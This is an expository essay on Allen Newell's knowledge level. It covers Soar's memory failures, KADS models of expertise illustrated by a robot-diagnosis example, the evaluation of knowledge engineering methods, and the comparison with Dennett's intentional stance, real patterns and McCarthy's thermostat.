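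Soar itself provides an example of a system that holds a fact and fails to use it. In a standard memory task, a person studies pairs of nonsense syllables, such as *gaf* and *bej*, and must later give the second when shown the first. Suppose Soar has already learned *bej* and looks it up by its first letter. While studying the pair, it uses the letter B to find *bej*, so chunking includes the B among the conditions of the new rule:

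IF the current item is *gaf* AND *bej*'s first letter, B, is in working memory, THEN the response is *bej*.

In the test, Soar sees only *gaf*. Nothing puts the B into working memory, so the rule does not fire and Soar gives no answer. An observer who knew that Soar had stored the pair and that it wanted to answer would have predicted success. Rosenbloom and colleagues avoided the failure by storing a partial description of the response, such as "begins with B", instead of a link to *bej* itself. When Soar sees *gaf*, it retrieves the description and uses it to look up *bej*. In terms of Newell's slogan equation, this change improved the access.

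Whether Soar knew the answer before this change depends on what else it could do. If it had a procedure for trying all 26 letters, it would eventually reach B, retrieve *bej* and satisfy the rule's conditions. By Dietterich's test it would have known the answer, and not giving it in time would be a failure of intelligence. Without such a procedure, extra time would not help, and by the same test Soar did not know the answer, even though the rule was in its memory. To judge how intelligent a system is, we first have to decide which of its failures come from slow access and which from no access.

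### A layer between the two levels?

The knowledge level describes Soar as an agent without parts, while a symbol-level description has to include its individual rules. Newell discussed whether problem spaces might form a layer between these levels, first in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, which presented Soar as a candidate theory of the human mind, and again in 1993. *Overview of Soar as a Unified Theory of Cognition* (Rosenbloom, Lehman and Laird, 1993) included such a layer in its four levels of description: the knowledge level, the problem-space level, the symbol level and a "technology level", at which Soar is a C program running on particular hardware. At the problem-space level, Soar is a set of interacting problem spaces, each representing a small, partly independent fragment of the world.

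The eight puzzle shows what the extra layer could add. From Soar's knowledge and goals, an observer can predict only that it will solve any solvable board. A description of Soar's problem spaces also includes the moves it will consider and the points where it must stop to work out which move is better. With that description, the observer can explain why one board takes Soar longer than another without listing the rules that supply the moves. Like the lower levels, and unlike the knowledge level, the extra layer has parts and proceeds by local steps.

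This makes the layer useful, but a level in Newell's sense must also reflect how systems work. Soar fits the description because its designers made it treat every task as a search through a problem space. Laird and colleagues adopted the problem space hypothesis, a much wider claim that all goal-directed symbolic activity is fundamentally organised this way. Soar's success on puzzles shows that one can build a system this way, but it is weak evidence that people, or programs with other designs, also have a problem-space level.

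Rosenbloom and colleagues matched the levels to timescales in humans. Retrieving what a symbol refers to takes about 10 milliseconds, an elementary choice about 100 milliseconds, a simple sequence of operations about a second, and reaching a goal about ten seconds. They called the level above that the rational band, where a person can be described by goals and knowledge. These timescales indicate roughly when Newell's approximation applies, which he had not specified in his address. But a person may need more than ten seconds to apply what they know, as when factoring 8,051.

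### Can data on performance test these ideas?

In 1993 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published eight reviews of Newell's book. One of them, *Unified Theories of Cognition: modeling cognitive competence*, objected that these ideas are about competence, so performance data cannot test them. Competence is what someone can do in principle, while performance is what they actually do, including slips, delays and lapses of memory.

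Research on practice illustrates the objection. Psychologists have found that the time a task takes falls as a power of the number of times a person has done it:

*T* = *B* × *N*^(−*a*)

*T* is the time on attempt number *N*, *B* is the time on the first attempt, and *a* measures how fast the person improves. If *B* is 100 seconds and *a* is 0.5, the fourth attempt takes 50 seconds and the sixteenth takes 25. Rosenbloom and colleagues report that this regularity led to a model of human practice, and later to a proposal for a general learning mechanism in machines. Researchers can use such data to test chunking, by checking whether Soar speeds up along the same curve, but not to test the knowledge level, which predicts the same correct answer on every attempt and doesn't predict how long it takes.

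The objection is more serious for the definition of intelligence. Dietterich pointed out that an observer who infers an agent's knowledge and goals from its behaviour will always arrive at a description that makes the behaviour rational. If Soar does not respond to *gaf*, the observer concludes that it does not know the response. Every system would then be using all the knowledge it has, so every system would count as perfectly intelligent.

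To find a shortfall, the observer needs separate evidence of what the system knows, which can come from comparing its performance under different conditions. If someone gives Soar the letter B as a hint, it can retrieve *bej* and complete the pair, just as a person may recall a name on hearing its first letter. Neither could have learned the answer from a single letter, so both must already have had it. This comparison uses only performance data, so the objection is too broad if it means that no such data can bear on competence. The objection does hold for times and errors recorded under one condition, which can't show whether an agent lacks a fact or has it but can't retrieve it.

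## Is the knowledge level too loose to guide engineering?

You can find out what Soar knows by giving it a hint and watching what it does, but engineers designing a new program have nothing to test yet. In the early 1980s, builders of expert systems (programs that do a specialist's work in a narrow field) usually interviewed a specialist and wrote down what they heard as if-then rules. This quickly produced small prototypes, but not large, reliable systems that other people could maintain. Some builders decided to describe what the specialist knows and how the specialist reasons before choosing any data structures. They used Newell's work to justify this approach and called the description a knowledge-level model.

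Basden counted 328 citations of Newell's address by May 2001, more than for any of Newell's other papers. Interest peaked more than ten years after publication, and most people who used the theory adopted only part of it.

Some engineers found that Newell had given them too little to work with. Schreiber, Akkermans and Wielinga (1991), in *On Problems with the Knowledge Level Perspective*, examined four complaints about his level:

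- It cannot represent control, which is the order in which a program takes its steps and the way it chooses what to do next.
- It may be computationally inadequate, because a description can ask for behaviour that no program could compute.
- It has little predictive power.
- It does not tell engineers how to build anything.

Suppose engineers want a program that helps a mechanic diagnose why a delivery robot has stopped. At Newell's level, the program's goal is to name the fault, and it knows how the robot works. The engineers can then use the principle of rationality to predict that the program will name the right fault if it knows enough to identify it. They cannot tell from this description alone what the program should check first, whether it will finish in time, or what code to write.

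### Sticklen's architecture

In *Problem-solving architecture at the knowledge level*, Jon Sticklen (1989) credited Newell with turning attention from representation to descriptions of problem solving that leave out the implementation. He thought such descriptions worked well for analysing existing programs but did little to show how a theory of problem solving could make predictions while ignoring the details of a program.

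His remedy was to add an architecture to the knowledge level. The engineer describes the agent as a group of simpler, cooperating subagents, which is possible whenever the agent's problem solving can be divided this way. In the mechanic's program, one subagent might propose kinds of fault, another might judge how well each kind fits the findings, and another might ask the mechanic for missing findings. If the description also specifies when each subagent calls on the others, an engineer can test it. For example, the program should ask about the battery light only after it has proposed an electrical fault, and a log of its questions could show that it doesn't.

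Newell had regarded a similar description of Hearsay-II as a mix of the knowledge level and the symbol level. Sticklen wanted to put the cooperation between the parts at the knowledge level, even though Newell's agent has no significant internal structure.

### Generic tasks and KADS

Sticklen's proposal belonged to a wider effort to find reusable patterns in the work of specialists. B. Chandrasekaran, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, argued that much of this work consists of a few recurring kinds of task, which he called generic tasks. Each combines a kind of problem with the form of knowledge it needs and a strategy for using that knowledge. They include:

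- Hierarchical classification, which places a case in a tree of categories. If a category fits, the program goes on to its subcategories. If it does not fit, the program drops the whole branch.
- Hypothesis matching, which judges how well a hypothesis fits the data.
- Plan selection and refinement, which chooses an outline plan from a stock of them and fills in the details.

The strategy can save a lot of work. Suppose a robot can have ten electrical, ten mechanical and ten software faults. A program that tests every fault tests 30 hypotheses. If only one of the three kinds fits, hierarchical classification tests 13: the three kinds, then the ten faults of that kind. An engineer who recognises the problem as classification also knows to ask the specialist for the categories, their subcategories and the signs of each.

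Chandrasekaran's generic tasks keep knowledge in the form that its use requires. European researchers made a different choice in KADS, a method for building expert systems that they developed between 1983 and 1994 in two projects funded by the European Community. They wanted to describe facts separately from the reasoning that uses them, so that an engineer could reuse either one. A KADS model of expertise has four layers:

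| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| Domain | Concepts, facts and relations, with nothing about how to use them |
| Inference | The basic reasoning steps, and the part that facts play in each |
| Task | The order of the steps and the conditions for repeating them |
| Strategy | The choice between tasks, and what to do if one fails |

An inference step is basic in that the rest of the model can't affect what happens inside it. The model specifies only the step's inputs and outputs, and the programmer decides how to implement it.

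Engineers rarely had to write the upper layers from scratch. KADS came with a library of skeleton models for common kinds of task, and an engineer would pick one and fill in the facts of the domain. Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999), in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*, counted six models in the original generic tasks and about 20 in the first version of KADS. Later methods, including its successor CommonKADS, let engineers assemble models from smaller pieces, which increased the number of models by orders of magnitude.

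### A diagnosis in four layers

The domain layer for the mechanic's program could contain this table of reasons why the robot might not move:

| Cause | Share of past breakdowns | Status light | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed wheel | 60% | On | Hums |
| Burnt-out motor | 30% | On | Silent |
| Flat battery | 10% | Off | Silent |

Nothing in the table indicates that it is meant for diagnosis. A teacher could use it to explain the robot, or a manager to decide which spare parts to order.

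The inference layer contains four steps:

1. **Cover** takes the complaint and returns the causes that could produce it.
2. **Select** takes the remaining causes and returns a finding that could separate them.
3. **Obtain** gets that finding from the mechanic.
4. **Compare** takes the finding and the remaining causes, and removes the causes that do not match.

These steps involve causes and findings but no wheels or batteries. The task layer puts them in order: cover the complaint, then select, obtain and compare until only one cause is left or no useful finding remains. The strategy layer deals with failure. For instance, if the light is off and the motor hums, no cause in the table matches, and the program might send for a technician.

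Suppose the wheel has jammed. The program starts with all three possible causes. If it selects the light first, the mechanic reports that the light is on, and the program rules out a flat battery. It then selects the motor, the mechanic reports that it hums, and the program rules out a burnt-out motor. After two checks, the jammed wheel is the only cause left.

It could have done this with one. A humming motor rules out both other causes, so a program that asks about the motor first can stop there. Over many breakdowns, the two orders require these average numbers of checks:

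- Light first: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9
- Motor first: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4

Checking the light first settles the diagnosis in one check only if the battery is flat, while checking the motor first does so whenever the wheel has jammed, which is more common. Both orders lead to the same diagnosis. An engineer can get the better order by having the select step choose the finding most likely to leave a single cause.

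An engineer could build a program that diagnoses printers by replacing the table and keeping the other layers. The pattern that stays the same is a problem-solving method.

### How well does KADS answer the complaints?

Schreiber and colleagues rejected all four complaints, drawing on their own experience with KADS and on more general arguments. They called Sticklen's extension unnecessary and partly unwanted. The mechanic's program shows how far KADS can support these conclusions.

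Even Newell's own terms can express some control. Asking about the motor is an action, and if the program has the goal of using few checks and knows how common each fault is, an observer can predict that it will ask about the motor first. This prediction also uses the rule of highest expected value, which Newell mentioned as a possible extension. The choice depends on facts about robots, so if a new type of battery starts to fail every week, the light may become the better first check.

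The order of the inference steps is harder to fit into Newell's theory. When the program compares a finding with the remaining causes, it does not act on its surroundings, and Newell's agent has no internal actions. The complaint about control is therefore correct for this part of what an engineer needs to specify. KADS can represent the order of the steps because it has a task layer, which Newell's theory lacks.

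KADS can describe control without Sticklen's subagents, so they look unnecessary. They may also commit the engineer to a design too early. If a model assigns proposing faults and judging them to different subagents, a programmer will probably write two modules, but the four inference steps don't need four modules. For a problem this small, the programmer could work out every case in advance and store the answers in a single table. However, the developers of KADS also had to add an account of control, which supports Sticklen on that point.

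Sticklen kept his position in *On The Relationship between Knowledge-based Systems Theory and Application Programs* (Sticklen and Wallingford, 1993), where he and Wallingford held that Newell's hypothesis would be helpful only if they extended it to include control knowledge. By then both sides were putting control into their models, but they still disagreed about whether this changed Newell's theory or merely applied it.

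A larger robot illustrates the complaint about computation. Suppose it has 30 parts and any combination of them may be faulty, which gives 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. An engineer can write in one line that the program finds the combination that best explains the findings, but testing every combination could take far too long. Some descriptions are impossible to implement fully. Levesque's ASK, for example, requires answers about first-order logic that no program can always deliver.

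Problem-solving methods deal with this by assuming more or by aiming lower. Fensel and Straatman, in *Problem-Solving Methods*, describe a method as an efficient strategy that depends on assumptions about the available knowledge and about what the program has to achieve. Benjamins, Fensel and Straatman, in *Assumptions of Problem-Solving Methods and their Role in Knowledge Engineering*, distinguish assumptions that strengthen the method from those that weaken the goal. Both kinds occur in the mechanic's program:

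- The engineers assume that the table lists the expected findings for every cause. This strengthens the method, because the program can look findings up and does not have to calculate how a faulty robot would behave.
- They also accept a program that considers only one fault at a time. This weakens the goal, and it reduces the 1.07 billion combinations to 30. If they allowed for pairs of faults as well, there would be 465.

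Stating the assumptions helps engineers foresee how the program will fail. If a robot has both a flat battery and a jammed wheel, its light is off and its motor is silent, so the program reports only a flat battery. The mechanic charges the battery, but the robot still does not move, so the mechanic has to run the program again to find the jammed wheel. That delay may be acceptable for a robot but not for a patient with two diseases.

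The complaint is right that a knowledge-level description does not guarantee that a program can meet it. Newell would have agreed, since he left the question of computing resources to the symbol level. The engineers contributed a way to notice some of these problems before writing the program, but they still have to examine the program, or at least its algorithm, to find out how long it will take to run.

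The complaint about Newell's original level seems too strong when it comes to prediction, since an observer can predict the delivery robot's route from its knowledge and goals alone. The problem is different with specialists. Everyone expects a good mechanic to find the fault, but an engineer who wants to copy the mechanic's reasoning needs to know how the mechanic finds it.

An engineer can also test a KADS model against what the expert does. If the model of the mechanic is right, she will listen to the motor before looking at the light, and she will stop if the motor hums. The engineer can ask her to think aloud during a breakdown and compare what she says with the model. The layers help to locate the source of a mismatch. If she looks at the light first because batteries have started to fail more often, the percentages in the domain layer are out of date. If she names a cause before she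 has checked anything, the inference or task layer is probably wrong. The test requires new cases, because the engineer built the model from her earlier explanations and it is bound to fit those.

The strongest complaint about the knowledge level is that it does not tell engineers how to build anything. Newell counted the lower levels as technologies, but he had no routine way to turn a knowledge-level description into a program. KADS gave more guidance, since a programmer can write the domain layer as a table, each inference step as a procedure and the task layer as a loop. But it gave little help later in design, when programmers had to choose algorithms and data structures.

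Writing the model was also not routine. Schreiber and Wielinga later divided the work in CommonKADS into three stages, in which engineers identify, specify and refine the knowledge. For specification, the central stage, they recommended starting either with the inference steps or with the domain and task knowledge in parallel, depending on the skeleton model. They also warned that there is no single correct solution and no best way to reach one. Two competent engineers could therefore interview the same mechanic and produce different models. This is normal in design, but by Newell's standard it makes the knowledge level a less developed technology than the levels below it.

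### Is this still Newell's level?

KADS engineers described steps, roles and loops, which Newell's agent does not have. Tim Menzies, a knowledge engineering researcher who wrote several critical reviews of this work, distinguished the engineers' sense of "knowledge level" from Newell's. In the engineers' sense, a knowledge base should separate facts about one domain from general problem-solving procedures that do not depend on the domain. Newell's sense does not divide knowledge this way, because the knowledge belongs to the agent as a whole.

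In Newell's sense, the mechanic's program knows how robots fail and wants to find the fault with few checks. A program that follows the four steps and one that looks up the stored answer in a table are the same agent if they know and want the same things. In the engineers' sense, only the program with the four steps follows the model closely, even though both ask the same questions and reach the same diagnosis.

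One could defend the engineers by treating the method as part of what the agent knows. A mechanic knows that wheels jam, and she also knows to list the possible causes before checking them. The structure is then in her knowledge, and the agent itself still has no parts. This defense works as long as the model describes what she could tell an apprentice, but not if it is meant to describe the order in which things happen inside her or a program, because that is a claim about a process.

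A KADS model therefore leaves out the implementation but keeps an outline of the process. In this way, it resembles the problem-space level that Newell's group proposed for Soar. Engineers lose nothing by working at such a level, and the outline may be just what they need. But a success for KADS is only indirect evidence for Newell's hypothesis, because the most useful parts of the model may be the ones that the knowledge level leaves out.

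Basden found the same ambiguity in a debate between van Heijst and colleagues and Nicola Guarino, who both used Newell's term. In his account, van Heijst and colleagues were concerned with what knowledge is about, and Guarino with how knowledge leads to rational behaviour. Newell had conflated the two themes. Basden feared that the theory's users would split into camps that used the same words for incompatible ideas.

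### Did the models help?

A working program is weak evidence for the theory its builders followed, because the theory is connected to the program only through the person who wrote it. If a good programmer reads about KADS and then builds a good diagnostic program, the credit may belong to KADS or to the programmer. Sticklen and Wallingford made this argument against their own field, where researchers often treated a successful application as strong support for a theory. They recommended that the field test its theories by experiment, as other sciences do.

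The best-known attempt at a comparison was Sisyphus, a series of exercises in which several research groups tackled the same problem, each with its own method. The first exercise was to allocate offices to the members of a research group, and a later one was to configure lifts. Readers could compare different models of the same task and see, for example, what one group treated as a fact about the domain and another built into its method.

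They were less suitable for finding out whether the models helped. Shadbolt and colleagues report that the people who took on each problem represented the methods being compared. An enthusiast who has spent years on a method may succeed with it where an ordinary engineer would not. Showing that a method helps would also require comparing them with engineers who do the same task without it, and measuring how much work each group put in. Several good solutions to the office problem would show that several methods can handle it, but not that any of the methods made the work easier.

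The 1999 review suggests that better tests were rare largely for practical reasons. Testing a technique for extracting knowledge requires specialists, who are scarce and expensive, and the review suggests a sample of more than 20 for a single technique. Testing the 20 or so models in the first version of KADS, each in three fields with 20 specialists per field, would take about 20 × 3 × 20 = 1,200 sessions, or twice as many with a comparison group that worked without a model. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of each model from that of the software and interviewing techniques that engineers used with it.

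Researchers at Nottingham University and their partners did manage to run controlled experiments on the techniques. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, they compared ways of getting knowledge out of people. One was protocol analysis, in which the specialist thinks aloud while working and an analyst studies the transcript. Others were more artificial, such as sorting cards that carry the names of objects or ideas. The participants included:

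- 16 archaeologists, eight of them specialists in flint tools and eight in pottery;
- eight specialists in the corrosion of metals, and 24 experts in another experiment;
- 32 final-year geography students, and 32 final-year medical students.

Protocol analysis captured a large amount of knowledge in the end, but it did relatively poorly because it took a lot of effort for what it produced. The artificial techniques did well. Software versions of the techniques showed no advantage over pen and paper.

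These results are useful to someone planning an interview, but they do not show whether a KADS model would improve it. They also show how uncertain small experiments can be. One of the experiments with archaeologists found that feedback on what people had said affected how much knowledge they supplied, but a later experiment with three times as many participants found no effect. Using students allows larger samples, and their teachers can mark the results, but students may not solve problems as experts do.

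Shadbolt and colleagues called the experimental evidence on the models themselves "meagre". Menzies similarly wrote in *Evaluation Issues for Problem Solving Methods* that work on these methods had "found questions, but not answers". He listed only five exceptions in which researchers had run an experiment several times with some variation between trials. One was the 1995 study by Corbridge, Major and Shadbolt. Repeated trials make this study more informative than a single demonstration, but its inclusion does not show that the models helped.

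Menzies disputed that such tests were impossible, naming 11 thorough evaluations from other parts of knowledge engineering, the oldest from 1978. But he did not think the lack of tests made research on problem-solving methods fatally flawed. The reviews therefore leave open whether engineers with a structured model build better programs than engineers without one. Shadbolt and colleagues pointed out that software engineering in general was no stricter about evaluation.

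Some rival methods did without such models. Paul Compton and Bob Jansen developed ripple-down rules, a method in which engineers start with a simple program and improve it case by case, without first writing an inference layer or a task layer. Suppose the program reports a jammed wheel, but the mechanic sees that the robot is stuck on a ramp. She adds an exception for robots on ramps, and the old rule still applies in all other cases.

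A related challenge came from situated cognition, the view that knowledge depends mostly on context and that people develop it by dealing with the problem at hand. Menzies (1996) pointed out in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* that if this view were true, engineers would have to change methods that reuse old descriptions to save work. A skeleton model of diagnosis might then be a poor guide to how a particular mechanic diagnoses a particular robot.

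Both challenges apply more to reusable models than to Newell. After the mechanic adds her exception, an observer can still say that the program knows about ramps, and can predict that it will no longer identify the wheel as the cause when a robot is stuck on one. If ripple-down rules proved to be the better way to build expert systems, that would count against the layers of KADS, but not against describing a program by what it knows.

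### What Newell regretted

Newell had complained about poor evaluation long before KADS. In a tutorial on speech understanding, he called inattention to performance analysis "a failing of research with AI programs from the start". His regret about the knowledge level was instead that nobody had worked it out in technical detail. According to Bobrow's report, he thought this step was necessary to show how useful the distinction between knowledge and symbols could be.

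By that time, a good deal of technical work used his term. Levesque had given exact definitions of TELL and ASK. Knowledge engineers had designed at least eight formal or executable languages for writing knowledge-level models, many of them based on KADS. With an executable language, an engineer can run the mechanic's model before anyone writes the final program, and check that the question about the motor comes first.

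Newell's regret is still understandable, because these projects developed different parts of the idea. Levesque's theory covers knowledge but not goals. The languages for KADS make tasks and inference steps precise, which Newell's agent lacks. To rely on the principle of rationality, an engineer would need a way to tell in advance whether a program with given knowledge and goals will act on them in the time it has, and neither project provides one. Researchers who wrote logics of belief, desire and intention did include goals, but they also faced a gap between the logic and a working program.

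## Is the knowledge in the system or in the observer's description?

A knowledge engineer can use a model of a mechanic's expertise without deciding whether anything in the mechanic's head matches it. Newell had to answer that question because he claimed the knowledge level exists in nature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also described computers in much the same way, by their beliefs and goals, but Newell thought Dennett's account made these depend on the observer.

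In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett reports that the designer of a chess program told him a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But the rival program had no rule about bringing the queen out early, and the habit came from the interaction of parts that dealt with other matters. One can therefore ask whether the belief was in the program or only in the designer's description of it.

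### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett had introduced his approach in *Intentional Systems* (1971), with a chess computer as his main example. He distinguished three strategies for predicting what the computer will do, and called them stances. Suppose the computer's queen is under attack and only one move saves it.

- From the physical stance, an observer starts with the physical state of the machine and the laws of nature. She calculates how the currents will flow and which move will result. This works in principle for any object, but for a computer the calculation would be hopelessly long.
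- From the design stance, she assumes that every part will do what its designers meant it to do. If she has the program, she can follow its instructions to the move without knowing anything about electronics.
- From the intentional stance, she treats the computer as a rational player that knows the rules and the position and wants to win. She predicts that it will save the queen, and she needs neither the wiring nor the program.

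If the computer leaves the queen where it is, its opponent may first suspect a trap, which keeps her in the intentional stance. If there is no trap, she may look for a programming error, and then for a broken part. Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope of predicting the computer's move was to work out the most rational one.

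*Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level* (Young and West, 2018) quotes Dennett's later recipe for the intentional stance. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to desire. She predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. Newell's observer more often asks what she would do in the agent's place, which misleads her if she is worse at chess than the program she is describing. With Dennett's recipe, even a novice can reason that a strong program ought to have noticed the threat to its queen.

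Dennett did not require an intentional system to have an inner life. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) quotes a passage in which Dennett set aside whether any computer could be conscious or really have thoughts. He wrote that some computers "undeniably are intentional systems" because people can predict them most efficiently by taking the intentional stance.

This test would be too easy if any successful prediction were enough to pass it. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagined crediting a lectern with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. The lectern does stay put, as a rational agent with that belief and desire would. But everyone could already predict this because lecterns don't move by themselves. Dennett did not count the lectern as a believer, since the belief and desire add nothing to the prediction.

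### What Newell and Dennett disagreed about

Newell traced Dennett's idea to Franz Brentano, who in 1874 used it to separate the mental from the physical. A hope or an expectation is about something, a property philosophers call intentionality, and Brentano's followers held that nothing physical could have it. Newell credited Dennett with dropping that assumption. AI researchers needed it dropped because they were trying to implement mental functions in physical machines.

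Newell had "little doubt" that he and Dennett were trying to characterise exactly the same class of systems, and that rationality played the same central role in both accounts. He matched the knowledge level to Dennett's intentional stance, and the symbol level to what Dennett called the subpersonal stance, which Dennett illustrated with flow diagrams of AI programs.

Newell found four differences between his knowledge level and Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett wrote about intentions and did not mention knowledge. In the papers Newell had seen, Dennett gave no technical analysis of intentions and did not explain in detail how the higher-level description reduces to the lower-level one. Dennett also left the levels "in the eye of the beholder", whereas Newell considered them real.

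*Intentional Systems* gives some support to Newell's reading of the last point. Dennett wrote there that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. But an observer can't make a strategy succeed by choosing it. Someone who assumes that a broken chess computer wants to win will predict its moves wrongly.

Newell and Dennett commented on each other's work in print. A 1986 volume edited by Zenon Pylyshyn and William Demopoulos included Newell's paper *The Knowledge Level and the Symbol Level* and a commentary by Dennett, *Is there an Autonomous 'Knowledge Level'?* (1986). Newell had used the word "autonomous" for the claim that one can define each level without mentioning the others. In 1988 *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published commentaries on Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance*. Newell asked in his, *The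 intentional stance and the knowledge level* (1988), how the two notions were related, and Dennett replied to the commentators together in the same issue.

Newell put his view more bluntly that September in a letter to an electronic newsletter, AIList Digest (1988), responding to questions Andrew Basden had posted about the knowledge level. He wrote that his group had come to see the level as "just another systems level", with no special philosophical character. An engineer who says "consider the circuit used for..." does not say that she is taking an electronic-circuits stance, and Newell saw no more reason to say that someone who describes a system by its knowledge is taking an intentional stance.

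This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the observer's role makes knowledge unreal. People have to choose every description of a system, including a circuit diagram. Newell called this choice "always pragmatic" because it depends on what people know about the system and what they need the description for. An engineer can choose to describe a machine's circuits or its program, but whether the machine has a program doesn't depend on her choice.

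The comparison is weaker when two observers disagree. Engineers who disagree about a voltage can measure it, but observers who disagree about whether a chess program believes in early queen moves have no equivalent measurement. Newell himself says that nobody can ever have knowledge "actually in hand", so the observers can only compare how well their descriptions explain the program's play.

### Is a level real because some systems lack it?

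Newell argued that the levels are real, and more than a point of view, because only some of the systems at one level, such as some electronic circuits, can also be described at the next.

Basden counts at least three statements of this conclusion in the address and one more ten years later, but he objects that Newell never justified it. The argument establishes that an observer can be wrong about whether a description fits, but not that every description an observer can be wrong about marks a level. For example, only some buildings are shaped like letters of the alphabet from above, and nobody can turn a round building into an H by ignoring detail. Yet letter-shaped buildings are not a level of architecture, because nothing else about a building follows from its being shaped like an H.

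The letter shapes lack a law of behaviour. In his 1988 letter, Newell distinguished a system level from a mere level of abstraction by saying that a system level needs such laws. He kept goals in the theory for the same reason, since something has to connect what an agent knows with what it does. This addition makes the argument much better. A set of symbols, or of knowledge and goals, belongs to a real level if one can use it to predict what the system will do next.

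The lectern is still a problem. Its only available action is to stay where it is. If an observer credits it with the goal of staying and the knowledge that staying achieves this, the principle of rationality gives the correct prediction. The principle does not exclude the lectern, although Newell needed some systems to lack a knowledge level. Dennett's requirement that the ascription improve on other ways of predicting would exclude it. So would a test in which the observer changes the evidence available to the system. The delivery robot changes its route when someone tells it that a door is locked, but no new evidence changes what the lectern does.

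When the argument rests on laws and useful predictions, Newell and Dennett are closer than Newell's phrase about the beholder suggests, since both need the predictions to succeed. They still differ because Newell places the knowledge level in the same series as circuits and programs, immediately above the symbol level. That placement could be wrong even if machines have knowledge. Basden points out that neural networks can produce results that are meaningful as knowledge, although they seem to have no symbol level. Such a system would lack the level Newell puts directly below knowledge, whereas Dennett's stance does not require underlying symbols.

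Young and West argue that the many failures of knowledge-level predictions need not count against the level's reality. They draw on a proposal by the philosophers Bechtel and Hamilton, who treat a symbol or rule as real when the conditions under which it works consistently and predictably (its boundary conditions) are met. They also read Newell as a pragmatist, for whom a concept's reality is inseparable from its practical effects.

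In his 1988 notes on *The Intentional Stance*, John McCarthy gives the example of a JK flip-flop, an electronic device that stores one bit. Its maker specifies what it will do only if the temperature and voltage stay within limits, exactly one of its two main inputs is on when the clock signal starts, and both inputs then hold steady for long enough. Outside these conditions the maker guarantees nothing, not even that two units will behave alike. Yet nobody concludes that the stored bit exists only in the engineer's description. McCarthy thought that intentional systems were similar, in that we can predict them from their beliefs and goals only if they start in a proper state and receive proper inputs. But a data sheet lists the flip-flop's conditions, and Newell had no such list for the knowledge level.

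### Real patterns

Dennett gave his fullest answer to whether beliefs are real in *Real Patterns* (1991). He used pictures made of ten rows of 90 dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, which made five black squares. It then changed some of the dots at random, from 1% in one picture to 50% in another. The squares were easy to see in some pictures but had disappeared in the one with 50% noise.

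He defined a pattern by how briefly one can describe the data, following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. A dot-by-dot copy of the picture takes 900 bits, one for each dot. The picture contains a pattern if some shorter description would reproduce it exactly, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

For these pictures, a shorter description would state the rule for the squares and then list the altered dots. If a proportion *p* of the dots has changed, Claude Shannon's theory of information gives the approximate length of the list:

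900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] bits

This comes to about 73 bits when 1% of the dots have changed and 730 bits when 25% have. At 50% it is the full 900, so the rule saves nothing and there is no pattern left. A picture with 25% noise contains a real pattern even though one dot in four doesn't fit it.

Dennett thought beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in what people and machines do. A chess computer shows how an unreliable prediction can still pick out something real. Suppose the computer makes 40 moves in a game and has 32 legal moves each time. Listing its moves takes 5 bits each, or 200 bits in total. Suppose also that an observer can predict half of the moves by assuming the computer wants to win. She needs 40 bits to mark which predictions were right and 5 bits for each of the 20 other moves, or 140 bits in total. Describing her method takes some additional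 space, but she can reuse it in every game.

The rival program's belief about its queen is a good candidate for such a pattern. No line of the program contains the belief, but any opponent can find it in the moves, and the first observer to notice it does not create it.

Dennett called his position a mild realism because it allows more than one pattern in the same data. Suppose the delivery robot takes route B on 95 days out of 100. One observer says it wants to spare its battery and treats the other five trips as noise. Another says it also wants to avoid crowds, which explains three of those five trips but makes the description longer. Dennett held that if the two descriptions balance accuracy and simplicity equally well, there need be no deeper fact about which goals the robot really has.

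Newell's theory includes a symbol level, so the observers' descriptions can be checked against the robot's program. If the program counts the people in the corridor before choosing a route, the second observer has good evidence. If it contains nothing like that, the result is less clear, because the chess program had no line about its queen either.

McCarthy gives a different reply in his notes, though he was discussing a puzzle from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Someone trying to decipher a long message will very rarely find two readings that both make sense of all of it. McCarthy thought a large, complex structure of beliefs was similarly unlikely to have a second interpretation that predicted equally well. This is a persuasive argument against the idea that an observer could replace all of an agent's beliefs with different ones, but it does not settle a small disagreement over whether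 the robot minds crowds.

Some critics saw no stable position between full realism about beliefs and giving them up altogether. They argued that beliefs are real in the ordinary way if they correspond to working parts of the brain, and that talk of beliefs is merely convenient if nothing in the brain corresponds to them. Dennett's definition of a pattern answers the second claim. A convenient fiction need not compress anything, but the observer who saves 60 bits on every game has found a regularity in the moves, whatever produces it. The definition does not explain why the regularity exists, which requires examining the program or the brain.

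### McCarthy and the thermostat

McCarthy had asked when it is right to credit a machine with beliefs in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). Newell thought that the essay made many of the same points as his address, though without a new system level. McCarthy gave two conditions:

- The ascription is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person.
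- It is *useful* when it helps people understand the machine's structure or its past or future behaviour, or helps them repair or improve it.

His simplest example was a thermostat. He attributed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or all right) and one goal, that the room be all right. It has no other beliefs, not even that it is a thermostat. When it believes the room is too cold, it signals to the furnace. Like a person, it can be mistaken, for instance if someone puts an ice cube next to it.

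McCarthy thought it was legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat but not especially necessary, since people can understand one without doing so. He chose the thermostat because such a simple case shows clearly what ascribing a belief involves. Ascribing beliefs becomes more useful as machines become harder to understand from their structure. Keeping legitimacy separate from usefulness lets people argue about whether thermostats have beliefs without having to settle how useful it is to say so.

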